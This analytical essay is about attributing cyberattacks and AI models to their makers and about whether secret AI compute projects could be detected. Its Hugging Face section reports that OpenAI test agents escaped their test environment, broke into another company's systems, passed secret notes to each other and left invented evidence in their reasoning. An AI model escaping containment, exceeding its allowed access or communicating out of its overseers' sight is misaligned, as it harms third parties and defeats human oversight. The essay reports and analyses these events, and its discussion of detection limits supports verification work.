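Fort replied that this confirmed his argument, because the system that tests and sorts a model's reports matters more than the model. He may be right, but AISLE builds such a system and benefits if customers believe him. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. A second security company, Vidoc, tried to reproduce some of the findings with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and had mixed results. Those are large models from leading developers, so Vidoc's successes suggest that Mythos had close competitors but don't show that a small model could replace it.

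Neither company's test measured everything that Mythos could do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that it improved on earlier models, and significantly so in simulated attacks that require many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* adds some evidence from outside the laboratory, reporting that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Other AI tools were also searching for flaws in those months, so Mythos may not account for the whole increase.

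AISLE's test therefore suggests that a small model may be enough to recognise a flaw once somebody has located the right passage. It sets no upper limit on what is needed to find that passage, or to build a model like Mythos.

### Reproducing knowledge without the means to use it

In an early experiment of this kind, the Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. After three years they had a design they considered credible. They recognised in their report that they had an advantage over the scientists of the 1940s in "knowing that a bomb could be built" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2025). They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, according to the laboratory.

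Nobody built the weapon, so it is uncertain whether the experiment succeeded. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) notes that two of the laboratory's reviewers thought the physicists' confidence unwarranted. Even if the design was sound, the experiment reproduced the knowledge needed to design a weapon but none of the industrial capacity needed to make one. A country would still have needed the nuclear material. The report estimated that the plants to make it would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and need several hundred staff.

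A published training method is like the design, and the chips and electricity for base training are like the plants, except that the product of base training can be copied. Pan's group didn't need Alibaba's computing power because it could download a model Alibaba had already trained. Cottier thought in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a model like GPT-3 on their own systems, although only well-funded companies and their partners had trained one. He estimated that running BLOOM, a free model of similar size, for a day cost about $240.

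## What do cyberattacks show about judging an actor by its skill?

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment tried to do on paper what most people thought only a great power could do. Investigators of cyberattacks have to judge who could have carried out a real attack. They find malicious software (malware) or the traces of a break-in, usually without knowing who is responsible. If the work looks too sophisticated for a criminal gang or a lone hacker, they tend to suspect a state, because a state can pay specialists for years without expecting to make money from their work.

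Investigators can't observe an attacker's staff or budget, though. They see the effect of an attack, estimate how much labour it took, and infer what kind of organisation could have paid for that labour, and they can be badly wrong about either the labour or the organisation.

### Why most analysts attribute Stuxnet to states

In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged industrial equipment. It exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows, which was extraordinary for a single program. The security firm Symantec, which analyzed it, estimated that five to ten core developers could have written it in about six months, not counting testers and managers. At $200,000 a year each, ten developers would have cost $1 million for those six months. A successful criminal gang could have afforded that, so the quality of the code alone did not show that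 a state was responsible.

Stuxnet's target was better evidence of who built it than the skill involved. The program did damage only when it found a particular arrangement of equipment, with machines in groups of 164. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz ran its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in groups of that size. Nearly 60% of the infected computers that Symantec counted were in Iran. Stuxnet's builders evidently had detailed knowledge of a guarded nuclear plant, and they probably needed similar centrifuges to test the program on. Few people outside a government could have had either, and the sabotage produced nothing to sell.

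The United States and Israel wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2012 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the two countries had built Stuxnet together. Neither government has officially confirmed this, but most analysts accept it. Without evidence about the target and motive, analysts would have known only that some well-funded group had written a very good program.

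### Solar Sunrise: a crisis mistaken for evidence

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified computers at several American military bases. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the intruders' traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, so officials suspected Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

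Within weeks, the investigation, codenamed Solar Sunrise, led to two Californian schoolboys aged 15 and 16. In March the Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who had coached them. The intruders had used a publicly known flaw for which the manufacturer had already published a fix.

The crisis made an Iraqi attack more likely, but it didn't make attacks by teenagers less likely. Suppose teenagers break into military computers 20 times in a typical month and Iraq never does, but the crisis raises the expected number of Iraqi break-ins to one. A break-in that month then has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being Iraqi. The Emirati connection is only weak evidence of Iraqi involvement, because intruders of all kinds send their traffic through other people's computers abroad.

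The people who were expecting DeepSeek's V4 and took Hunter Alpha for it made much the same mistake.

### Mirai: a tool that multiplied a few people's effort

In autumn 2016, a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of poorly protected cameras, home routers and other devices, which its users then used to flood websites with traffic. On 21 October, such a flood hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of the day. A month earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had written that somebody, probably a state such as China or Russia, was testing how to take down the internet. After the attack, some commentators suspected Russia.

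Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai and pleaded guilty in December 2017. Their motives were commercial and included a rivalry among companies that hosted servers for the video game Minecraft.

A different group attacked Dyn. Jha had published Mirai's code three weeks earlier, at the end of September 2016, so anyone could adapt it. In December 2020 American prosecutors announced that a member of the group, who had been a minor in 2016, had admitted taking part in the attack. The group had built its own version of Mirai and was trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Dyn's other customers suffered because they depended on the same company.

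The size of the outage was a poor measure of the attackers' skill because it depended on how many insecure devices existed and how many websites relied on Dyn, and the attackers had created neither condition. They didn't even need the skill to write Mirai, just as Cursor didn't need to train Kimi K2.5.

### Olympic Destroyer: clues planted to incriminate somebody else

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' network and took down the official website. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, different security firms found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

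One clue, Olympic Destroyer's Rich header, seemed close to conclusive. Microsoft's programming tools leave this hidden record in each program they build, listing the tools and versions used. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in malware by Lazarus, a group that the United States links to North Korea. In March 2018 the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that the header was forged. It listed an old version of the tools, but the program contained code that only a newer version could have produced.

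A perfect match between two programs can be worthless as evidence of who wrote them if somebody has a reason to fake it. An investigator might start by thinking that a new program is equally likely to come from Lazarus, a North Korean group, or from a Russian group, and that a new Lazarus program has a 5% chance of carrying exactly the same header as an old one. If a Russian program could carry that header only by coincidence, with a probability of 0.01%, a match favours Lazarus by 500 to 1. But if there is also a 10% chance that the Russian group would try to incriminate Lazarus, and a 50% chance that it would copy this header if it did, a match is about 5% likely whichever group wrote the program, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

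Kaspersky made progress by comparing the header with another trait that the forger had neglected. Suppose 1% of genuine headers and 80% of forged ones contradict the program they are in. A contradiction then shifts the odds against North Korea by a factor of 80, but it can't identify the forger, because anyone could have copied the header.

Other evidence pointed to Russia. That February, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and thought it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks, but no court has tested the charges. Russia had a plausible motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under its own flag for doping. If the charges are right, the investigators who assumed a state was responsible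 were right, and the false clues misled some of them only about which state.

### VoidLink and its imaginary teams

Modern AI can multiply one person's effort much as Mirai did, but it does so in writing the program itself. In January 2026 Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) described Linux malware that the Israeli security company's analysts had first taken for the product of a large development effort. According to CTech's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, they had believed that a well-resourced organisation made it for commercial use or espionage. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) reports that they caught VoidLink early in its development and that nobody had used it in an active attack.

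The developer had left a folder on a publicly accessible server. It contained source code and planning documents for three teams, each with its own programming language, schedule and coding rules. The earliest plan covered 20 weeks, and the whole project appeared to cover more than 30. At first sight, these documents supported the theory that an organisation had built VoidLink.

The dates in the files didn't fit that theory. The earliest plan was from 27 November 2025. By 4 December, according to a test report in the folder, the software was already working and had more than 88,000 lines of code, or about 12,600 lines a day. Check Point's analysts had also watched VoidLink gain new functions much faster than scheduled. They noticed a contradiction between two sets of records, as Kaspersky had with Olympic Destroyer.

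The folder also contained files that TRAE SOLO, an AI programming assistant, generates automatically, including the developer's instructions to it. The developer had asked it for a detailed plan and then apparently used the plan to direct its programming. So the three teams probably never existed. The AI had written the sort of plan that a company with three teams would write, and Check Point reports no sign that the developer meant the plan to deceive anyone.

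To test this explanation, Check Point's researchers gave the recovered documents to an AI model in the same programming environment. The model produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This is good evidence that AI could have written most of the program from those plans. It doesn't show how hard the plans were to create, because the researchers began with finished ones, whereas the developer had supplied existing code and some design ideas.

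The evidence that one person wrote VoidLink is weaker than the evidence that AI was used heavily, because two or three people sharing an account could have left much the same files. In its January report, Check Point said only that a single individual was "likely" in charge, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) later dropped the word "likely". Even if one person did write VoidLink, that person may have worked for a state or a company. The files correct the estimate of how much labour VoidLink took but don't show who paid for it.

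Check Point's analysts might never have revised their first opinion without the open folder. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI's part in making malware is often invisible in the finished program. If most developers who make malware with AI are more careful, investigators will keep wrongly crediting some of their programs to teams, and nobody will correct the mistake. Check Point sells protection against such threats and benefits if customers take the warning seriously, but its account of VoidLink is more credible because the company admits an embarrassing mistake.

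### Who broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. Staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, because commercial models had refused to process records containing real attack commands. They worked out the order of events and which passwords and other credentials the agents had reached. They also thought, correctly, that the agents were running on software made for security research.

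Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible or which model the agents used. In its disclosure, it mentioned two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open model without restrictions. Both were wrong. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on its own models for a test, and the agents had broken out of the test environment to look for the answers. Hugging Face had left the right candidate off its list, as had the people who forgot Xiaomi when guessing who had made Hunter Alpha.

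| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and names no culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected behaviour by agents in a test, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
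| 20 July | The two companies compare records and find several matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

After the announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), wrote that his company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. If so, the company had correctly inferred the kind of organisation from the agent's capability. But the disclosure of 16 July doesn't mention the suspicion, and people tend to remember their correct guesses better than their wrong ones.

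The breach's sophistication was weak evidence of who had built the agent. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that technology available well outside the frontier laboratories could carry out such a breach, and that his company's agents had achieved similar results without the latest models. Barry (2026) argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. If both are right, the agent's skill is consistent with a frontier laboratory but doesn't rule out many other attackers.

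Suppose an outsider initially thought a deliberate attack was 50 times as likely as an accident at a frontier laboratory. If a laboratory's agents had a 90% chance of being this skilled and other attackers' agents had a 30% chance, seeing that skill would raise the odds of an accident from 1:50 to 3:50, or about 6%. If Suiche is right, the 30% should be higher, and the skill would be even weaker evidence of an accident.

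The intruder's choice of targets was more informative, as it had been with Stuxnet. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for things a human attacker could sell, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. If this behaviour was ten times as likely from agents in a test as from other attackers, the odds rise to 30:50, a probability of 38%. The factor of ten may be too high, because a spy could also want such data. Wolf, too, was speaking after the intruder's identity became public. Even if an outsider had been certain that a frontier laboratory was responsible, these clues would not have shown which one.

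### The records that settled it

Details unrelated to skill linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July its staff found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in. The two companies may therefore have been investigating the same incident, although two separate intruders could have stolen the same credentials.

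Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found two more matches, the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the same account on the outside service. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because an intruder could have gone through OpenAI's network, as the Solar Sunrise intruders had gone through the Emirates. But OpenAI could also see in its own records that its agents had put the files in that account. The case became convincing when the two companies compared their evidence.

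Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face's disclosure. Some of its staff had seen warning signs. On 27 June an alert led them to agents misusing an internal server, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Even so, an OpenAI spokesperson asked on 18 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face could honestly have said that there was no sign of it. A denial is weak evidence if the organisation doesn't know what its systems have been doing.

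The first public accounts still left room for doubt. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies had described materially different routes into the system, though OpenAI's later report covers both as parts of one intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised scepticism because a company that says its model escaped and hacked a partner is also advertising the model's capability. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's description of the attack as unprecedented, but a weaker reason to doubt that OpenAI was responsible, since Hugging Face had found the matching credentials, server name and account in its own investigation and had reported the break-in to the police.

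Identifying the models accurately took longer. OpenAI (2026) first identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it corrected its description of the second model, calling it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to the technical report, the prototype did most of the work. Someone searching OpenAI's public list of models for the one responsible would have found only GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part.

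The agents had also unintentionally left misleading traces. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a study of the incident, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that code from the test was scattered across Hugging Face's systems and looked exactly like real malware used to hide an intruder. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell the test code from real malware. Lee also warned of invented evidence in the agents' written reasoning. Investigators are used to asking whether a human attacker planted a clue, but AI agents can produce many false clues without intending to deceive anyone.

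### Do the same mistakes apply to AI models?

Attackers have much stronger reasons to hide than most model developers do. They risk prison or retaliation, while the developers of Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha all soon came forward. A matching tokenizer is therefore better evidence of who built a model than a matching Rich header is of who wrote a piece of malware, even though somebody could copy either one. This advantage would disappear if a developer wanted the public to blame a competitor.

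Guesses about who built a model are also easier to check when the developer soon claims it. Governments rarely confess to cyberattacks, so investigators often never learn whether they were right. The cases in which the truth came out are not a fair sample, so we can use them to learn how attribution can fail but not to estimate how often it does. Solar Sunrise is famous partly because the culprits were so young, while an investigator who correctly blames a state for a routine theft of documents gets far less attention.

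Most malware mainly takes labour to write, and AI can now supply much of it. Training a large base model also takes thousands of chips, so a lone author is much more plausible for a program like VoidLink than for a new base model. This difference in plausibility is smaller for a service built on somebody else's model, like Land's puzzle solver.

The evidence that worked best for identifying attackers was knowledge that only a few organisations could have had, which is what investigators looked for in Stuxnet. Similar evidence can help identify who built a model. Pony Alpha's token counts, for example, showed traces of a vocabulary that Z.ai had not yet released. Such private knowledge narrows the list of candidates much more than a high score does.

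When an AI agent carries out an attack, investigators have to identify both the model and whoever was running it. If Hugging Face's analysts had found that the agents used GLM-5.2, they would have known that Z.ai trained the model but not who was running it, because anyone with enough hardware could have downloaded it. If the agents had used a commercial model, the company serving it could have searched its access records for the customer. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, but nobody there had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so investigators would not have found a person who chose the target.

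## Could the developer of a frontier model stay unnoticed?

The public learned of OpenAI's research prototype because it broke into another company's systems, and of Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha because their developers offered them to users. Without a break-in or a release, outsiders would have no answers, token counts or error messages to test. They could notice the developer only from the resources it used or from what its staff and suppliers wrote down.

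Hiding a model is much easier than hiding a developer. A company with well-known data centres can train another model in them without any change visible to outsiders, whereas a newcomer has to obtain chips, power and staff, which outsiders could notice.

### What a large project leaves behind

The largest projects are too big to go unnoticed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion, about two years of building, a few thousand construction workers and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Smaller projects leave the same kinds of traces, but fewer people notice.

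| Trace | Who can see it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling equipment, generators | Anyone who buys satellite images | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Power connection | The utility and the grid operator | Whether the power goes to AI |
| Chip purchases | Manufacturers and distributors | Where resold chips end up |
| Financing | Lenders and investors, and the public if the company is listed | How much of the money goes into one model |
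| Permits and procurement records | Anyone, where the authorities publish them | Whether the plans went ahead |
| Staff profiles and job advertisements | Anyone who looks | People who have no profile |
| Papers and public code | Anyone | Whatever the company keeps to itself |

Even sensitive buyers leave public records, because they have to tell suppliers what they want. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's army published over three years. The documents show the army acquiring advanced American chips, as well as models trained on such chips or distilled from American models. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists purchases by Chinese universities in similar detail, including a facial recognition server for a smart classroom.

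Governments can also buy chips in secret, though these purchases sometimes become public. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an automatically generated summary of press reports, describes a secret package to buy chips and infrastructure for American intelligence agencies. Outsiders can't tell how many similar packages have gone unreported.

Chip sales leave a fairly complete record because only a few companies make the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million. That is a small share of the total, but nearly 500 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Resold chips are especially hard to trace. The American think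 tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips in an incomplete search of three Chinese online marketplaces.

Outsiders can also count some of a company's researchers. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimated how many employees of IT consultancies could do machine learning research, using keyword filters and language models to sort LinkedIn profiles. It also searched the affiliations on research papers. The same approach might reveal that an unknown company was hiring many researchers. Job advertisements and contributions to public software are less complete evidence, since a company may recruit through personal contacts and publish no code.

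### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute estimates the number of chips in a data centre without entering it. An AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. This equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguishes the site from a warehouse.

One building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates, from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that these towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

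The next step is to work out the IT power, which is the power that reaches the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site draws up to 1.2 times its IT power in total, and that the cooling capacity lies somewhere between the two. The building's IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 MW. Then

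number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

where the overhead, about 1.74 for Google's chips, covers the other equipment in the servers and the network. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the company owned at the time. It converts the result to H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same computing power. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026.

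Epoch AI says that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's prediction, but that about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4. For Omaha, a factor of 1.4 gives a range of 169 to 332 MW, or 142,000 to 279,000 H100-equivalents if the chip types are right. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI had used those figures to tune the model, so it may do worse on new sites. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

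In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 MW. At Epoch AI's usual rates of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a site of that size costs between $28 billion and $36 billion, so its developer would have to hide the financing as well as the building.

Satellite images don't show whose model a data centre's chips are training. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. AI companies often rent computing power under secret agreements. In those cases, the images identify the data centre's owner, but only the owner's accounts identify the customer. George Washington University's national security news site reported that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, but that count doesn't show which developers use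 them.

Outsiders also haven't found every site. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since the database concentrates on large American sites. Some of Amazon's buildings are also hard to recognize because they hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

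### How small can a capable developer be?

Satellite images are much less useful for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that the limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also less useful for small sites, because there are many more of them to check. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW.

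According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have drawn less than 3 MW, well below the limit. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need for V3's base training and for a run as large as Grok 4's, if every chip worked as fast as DeepSeek's.

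| Chips | Can outsiders find the site? | V3's base training | A run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Probably not from images | 54 days | 22 years |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless the owner hides it | 11 days | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 | Very probably, though a hidden site is possible | 1 day | 5.5 months |

A developer could complete a training run the size of V3's in a building that looks quite ordinary from above, but not a run the size of Grok 4's. By the usual formula, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash took about as much compute as V3, so a run that size can still produce a very capable model in 2026. The experiments that come before such a run are harder to hide. If Patel and colleagues are right that DeepSeek and its parent shared about 50,000 chips, those chips would draw around 65 MW, though not necessarily all in one place.

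### When silence is evidence

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, searched foreign journals for responses to his work. He found almost nothing on nuclear fission, even from American physicists who had written about it often. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. He was right about the Americans, who had begun withholding such papers in 1940. By the time he wrote, Soviet spies had also reported to Moscow on British bomb research.

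The lack of fission papers is evidence of a secret project only if it would have been surprising without one. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and scientists build their careers by publishing. Suppose there was a 90% chance that fission papers would disappear from the journals if there was a bomb project and a 5% chance if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 18, which would raise the probability of a project from 1% to about 15%. The 5% may be too low, since the war had also moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. Flyorov could have tested this explanation by checking whether papers on subjects with no military use had become equally scarce.

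The same reasoning reveals much less today. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training recipe in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on how training compute affects performance in 2022. It urges companies to return to such openness, which they have largely given up for commercial reasons. If a company with nothing unusual to hide has an 85% chance of keeping its methods secret, and one with a secret breakthrough has a 95% chance, then secrecy is only about 1.1 times as likely from the company with the breakthrough, and a 1% suspicion of a breakthrough stays at about 1%. A sudden change would be more informative, for example if a company that had published every model's weights stopped doing so in the same month that its best-known researchers stopped writing papers. Even then, a new commercial strategy would be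 the more likely explanation.

Missing evidence doesn't make a secret project more likely, even when concealment could explain why it is missing. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge Chinese military building site might house a secret AI project. The paper acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that China would try to conceal any. A finished data centre of that size would probably need visible cooling equipment and a substation, so if they never appear, that should count against the theory.

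### DeepSeek before January 2025

In January 2025 many people reacted to DeepSeek as if it had come from nowhere. In fact, the company and its parent, High-Flyer, had published a great deal:

| Date | What was already public |
|---|---|
| 2021 | High-Flyer was building a cluster of about 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips |
| May 2023 | The founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the chips and his plans for general AI in a Chinese interview |
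| November 2023 | DeepSeek released its first models, for programming and general text |
| February 2024 | A paper on mathematics described the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek released V2, whose low price led Chinese competitors to cut theirs |
| August 2024 | A paper described the 10,000-chip cluster in detail |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek offered a preview of its reasoning model |
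| December 2024 | DeepSeek published V3's weights, its chip-hours and the $5.6 million figure |

Technology shares fell on 27 January, a month after the V3 report and a week after R1. Anyone who had followed DeepSeek would have known that it had thousands of chips, an able team and a reasoning model close to release. They would not have known how many chips it had in all, what text it trained on or what R1 had cost, because those facts were secret. Most outsiders hadn't been paying attention, partly because some of the public record was in Chinese and partly because they expected a serious competitor to be larger or better known.

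Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, drew a different lesson. He said of China's developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and added that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times, 2025). This may be a sensible precaution for a defence planner, but DeepSeek is poor evidence for it because the company had shown the public its reasoning model two months before the shock.

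### Models that never leave the company

An inattentive outsider can catch up by reading what a company has published, but this doesn't help with a model that the company uses only internally, because nobody outside can test it. DeepMind's Gopher went unmentioned in public for a year after it was finished, and OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Both developers were famous, and watching their buildings would have shown that they could train such models without revealing whether they had.

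In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told the same commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, including AI that can improve itself, while Chinese companies try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. If he is right, a Chinese company would gain little from keeping a model private, but an American one might keep its best model to speed up its own research.

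*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers how long a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret. It describes secrecy as plausible if AI that automates AI research produces extremely powerful systems within months. It also lists objections: developers may need customer data to train their best models, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know.

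The last objection depends heavily on team size. If each person who knows the secret has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 12% for a team of 13, like Arcee's model builders, and 80% for a company of 160, like DeepSeek. Real leaks aren't independent, since people who share a grievance may all talk or all stay loyal. Still, if AI lets smaller teams build capable models, fewer people will be in a position to tell outsiders about them.

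### Would anyone detect a secret national project?

A government can pay for a project without investors or customers, and it can punish people who reveal it. Researchers have studied whether others would notice such a project, mostly because countries might one day agree to limit AI and would want to check for cheating.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by a RAND researcher, considers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared models were developed as claimed, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. A cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch cheating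 on three of the tasks 90% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a cheat would hide a data centre, and the system as a whole would catch the cheating only 30% of the time.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They conclude that countries could eventually become confident in such a system, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been thoroughly tested. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though it's unclear how well they would work.

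If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work each had a 40% chance of exposing a project, and each succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would expose it. But all three are likely to fail against a small and loyal team, so the combined chance could be much closer to 40%.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is also fairly optimistic. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful about hidden sites. They think a determined state could possibly hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. They consider finding such sites the weakest part of any agreement, because monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain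 possible even for small amounts of compute.

The most specific estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to monitor each other's AI development. The underlying estimate, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that both countries act competently. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

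These percentages are shares of the world's compute, not probabilities of detection. Likewise, the 98.5% figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is the share of existing chips that it says the two countries could track down. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, of which 0.1% to 1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The comments give a median of 1.5 million. A project of that size could repeat Grok 4's training in about 11 days, but by then the monitored developers would have more than 100 times as much compute. *Introducing Plan A* reports the forecasters' calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

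The median also leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project after it starts, and the bar of "unambiguous evidence" is high. Spies or power records might give the United States good reason for suspicion long before it had proof. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain, so the range is an informed guess. The estimate also assumes chip tracking and inspections that don't exist today.

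One objection to all these assessments is that a project needn't occupy one large site. Developers are getting better at training a single model across many locations, each perhaps too small to attract attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) answers that the project still has to buy all the chips. Investigators already catch people who split bank transfers into small amounts to avoid reporting rules, and could look for split chip purchases similarly. The paper concedes that no single method would be enough against a determined state, but argues that several together could reveal a secret project.

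A developer that rents computing power buys no chips and puts up no building. The company that owns the chips could still notice a customer using thousands of them for months, if it had a reason to look and a duty to report what it found.

The hardest objection to answer is that matching a given model takes less compute over time. Grok 4's training took about 150 times as much compute as V3's. A developer could match Grok 4 with a run the size of V3's after about 15 months at the fastest published rate of algorithmic progress, or about four and a half years at the slowest. That run would need 2,048 chips for less than two months, and a site that small is already too small for the satellite classifier to find.
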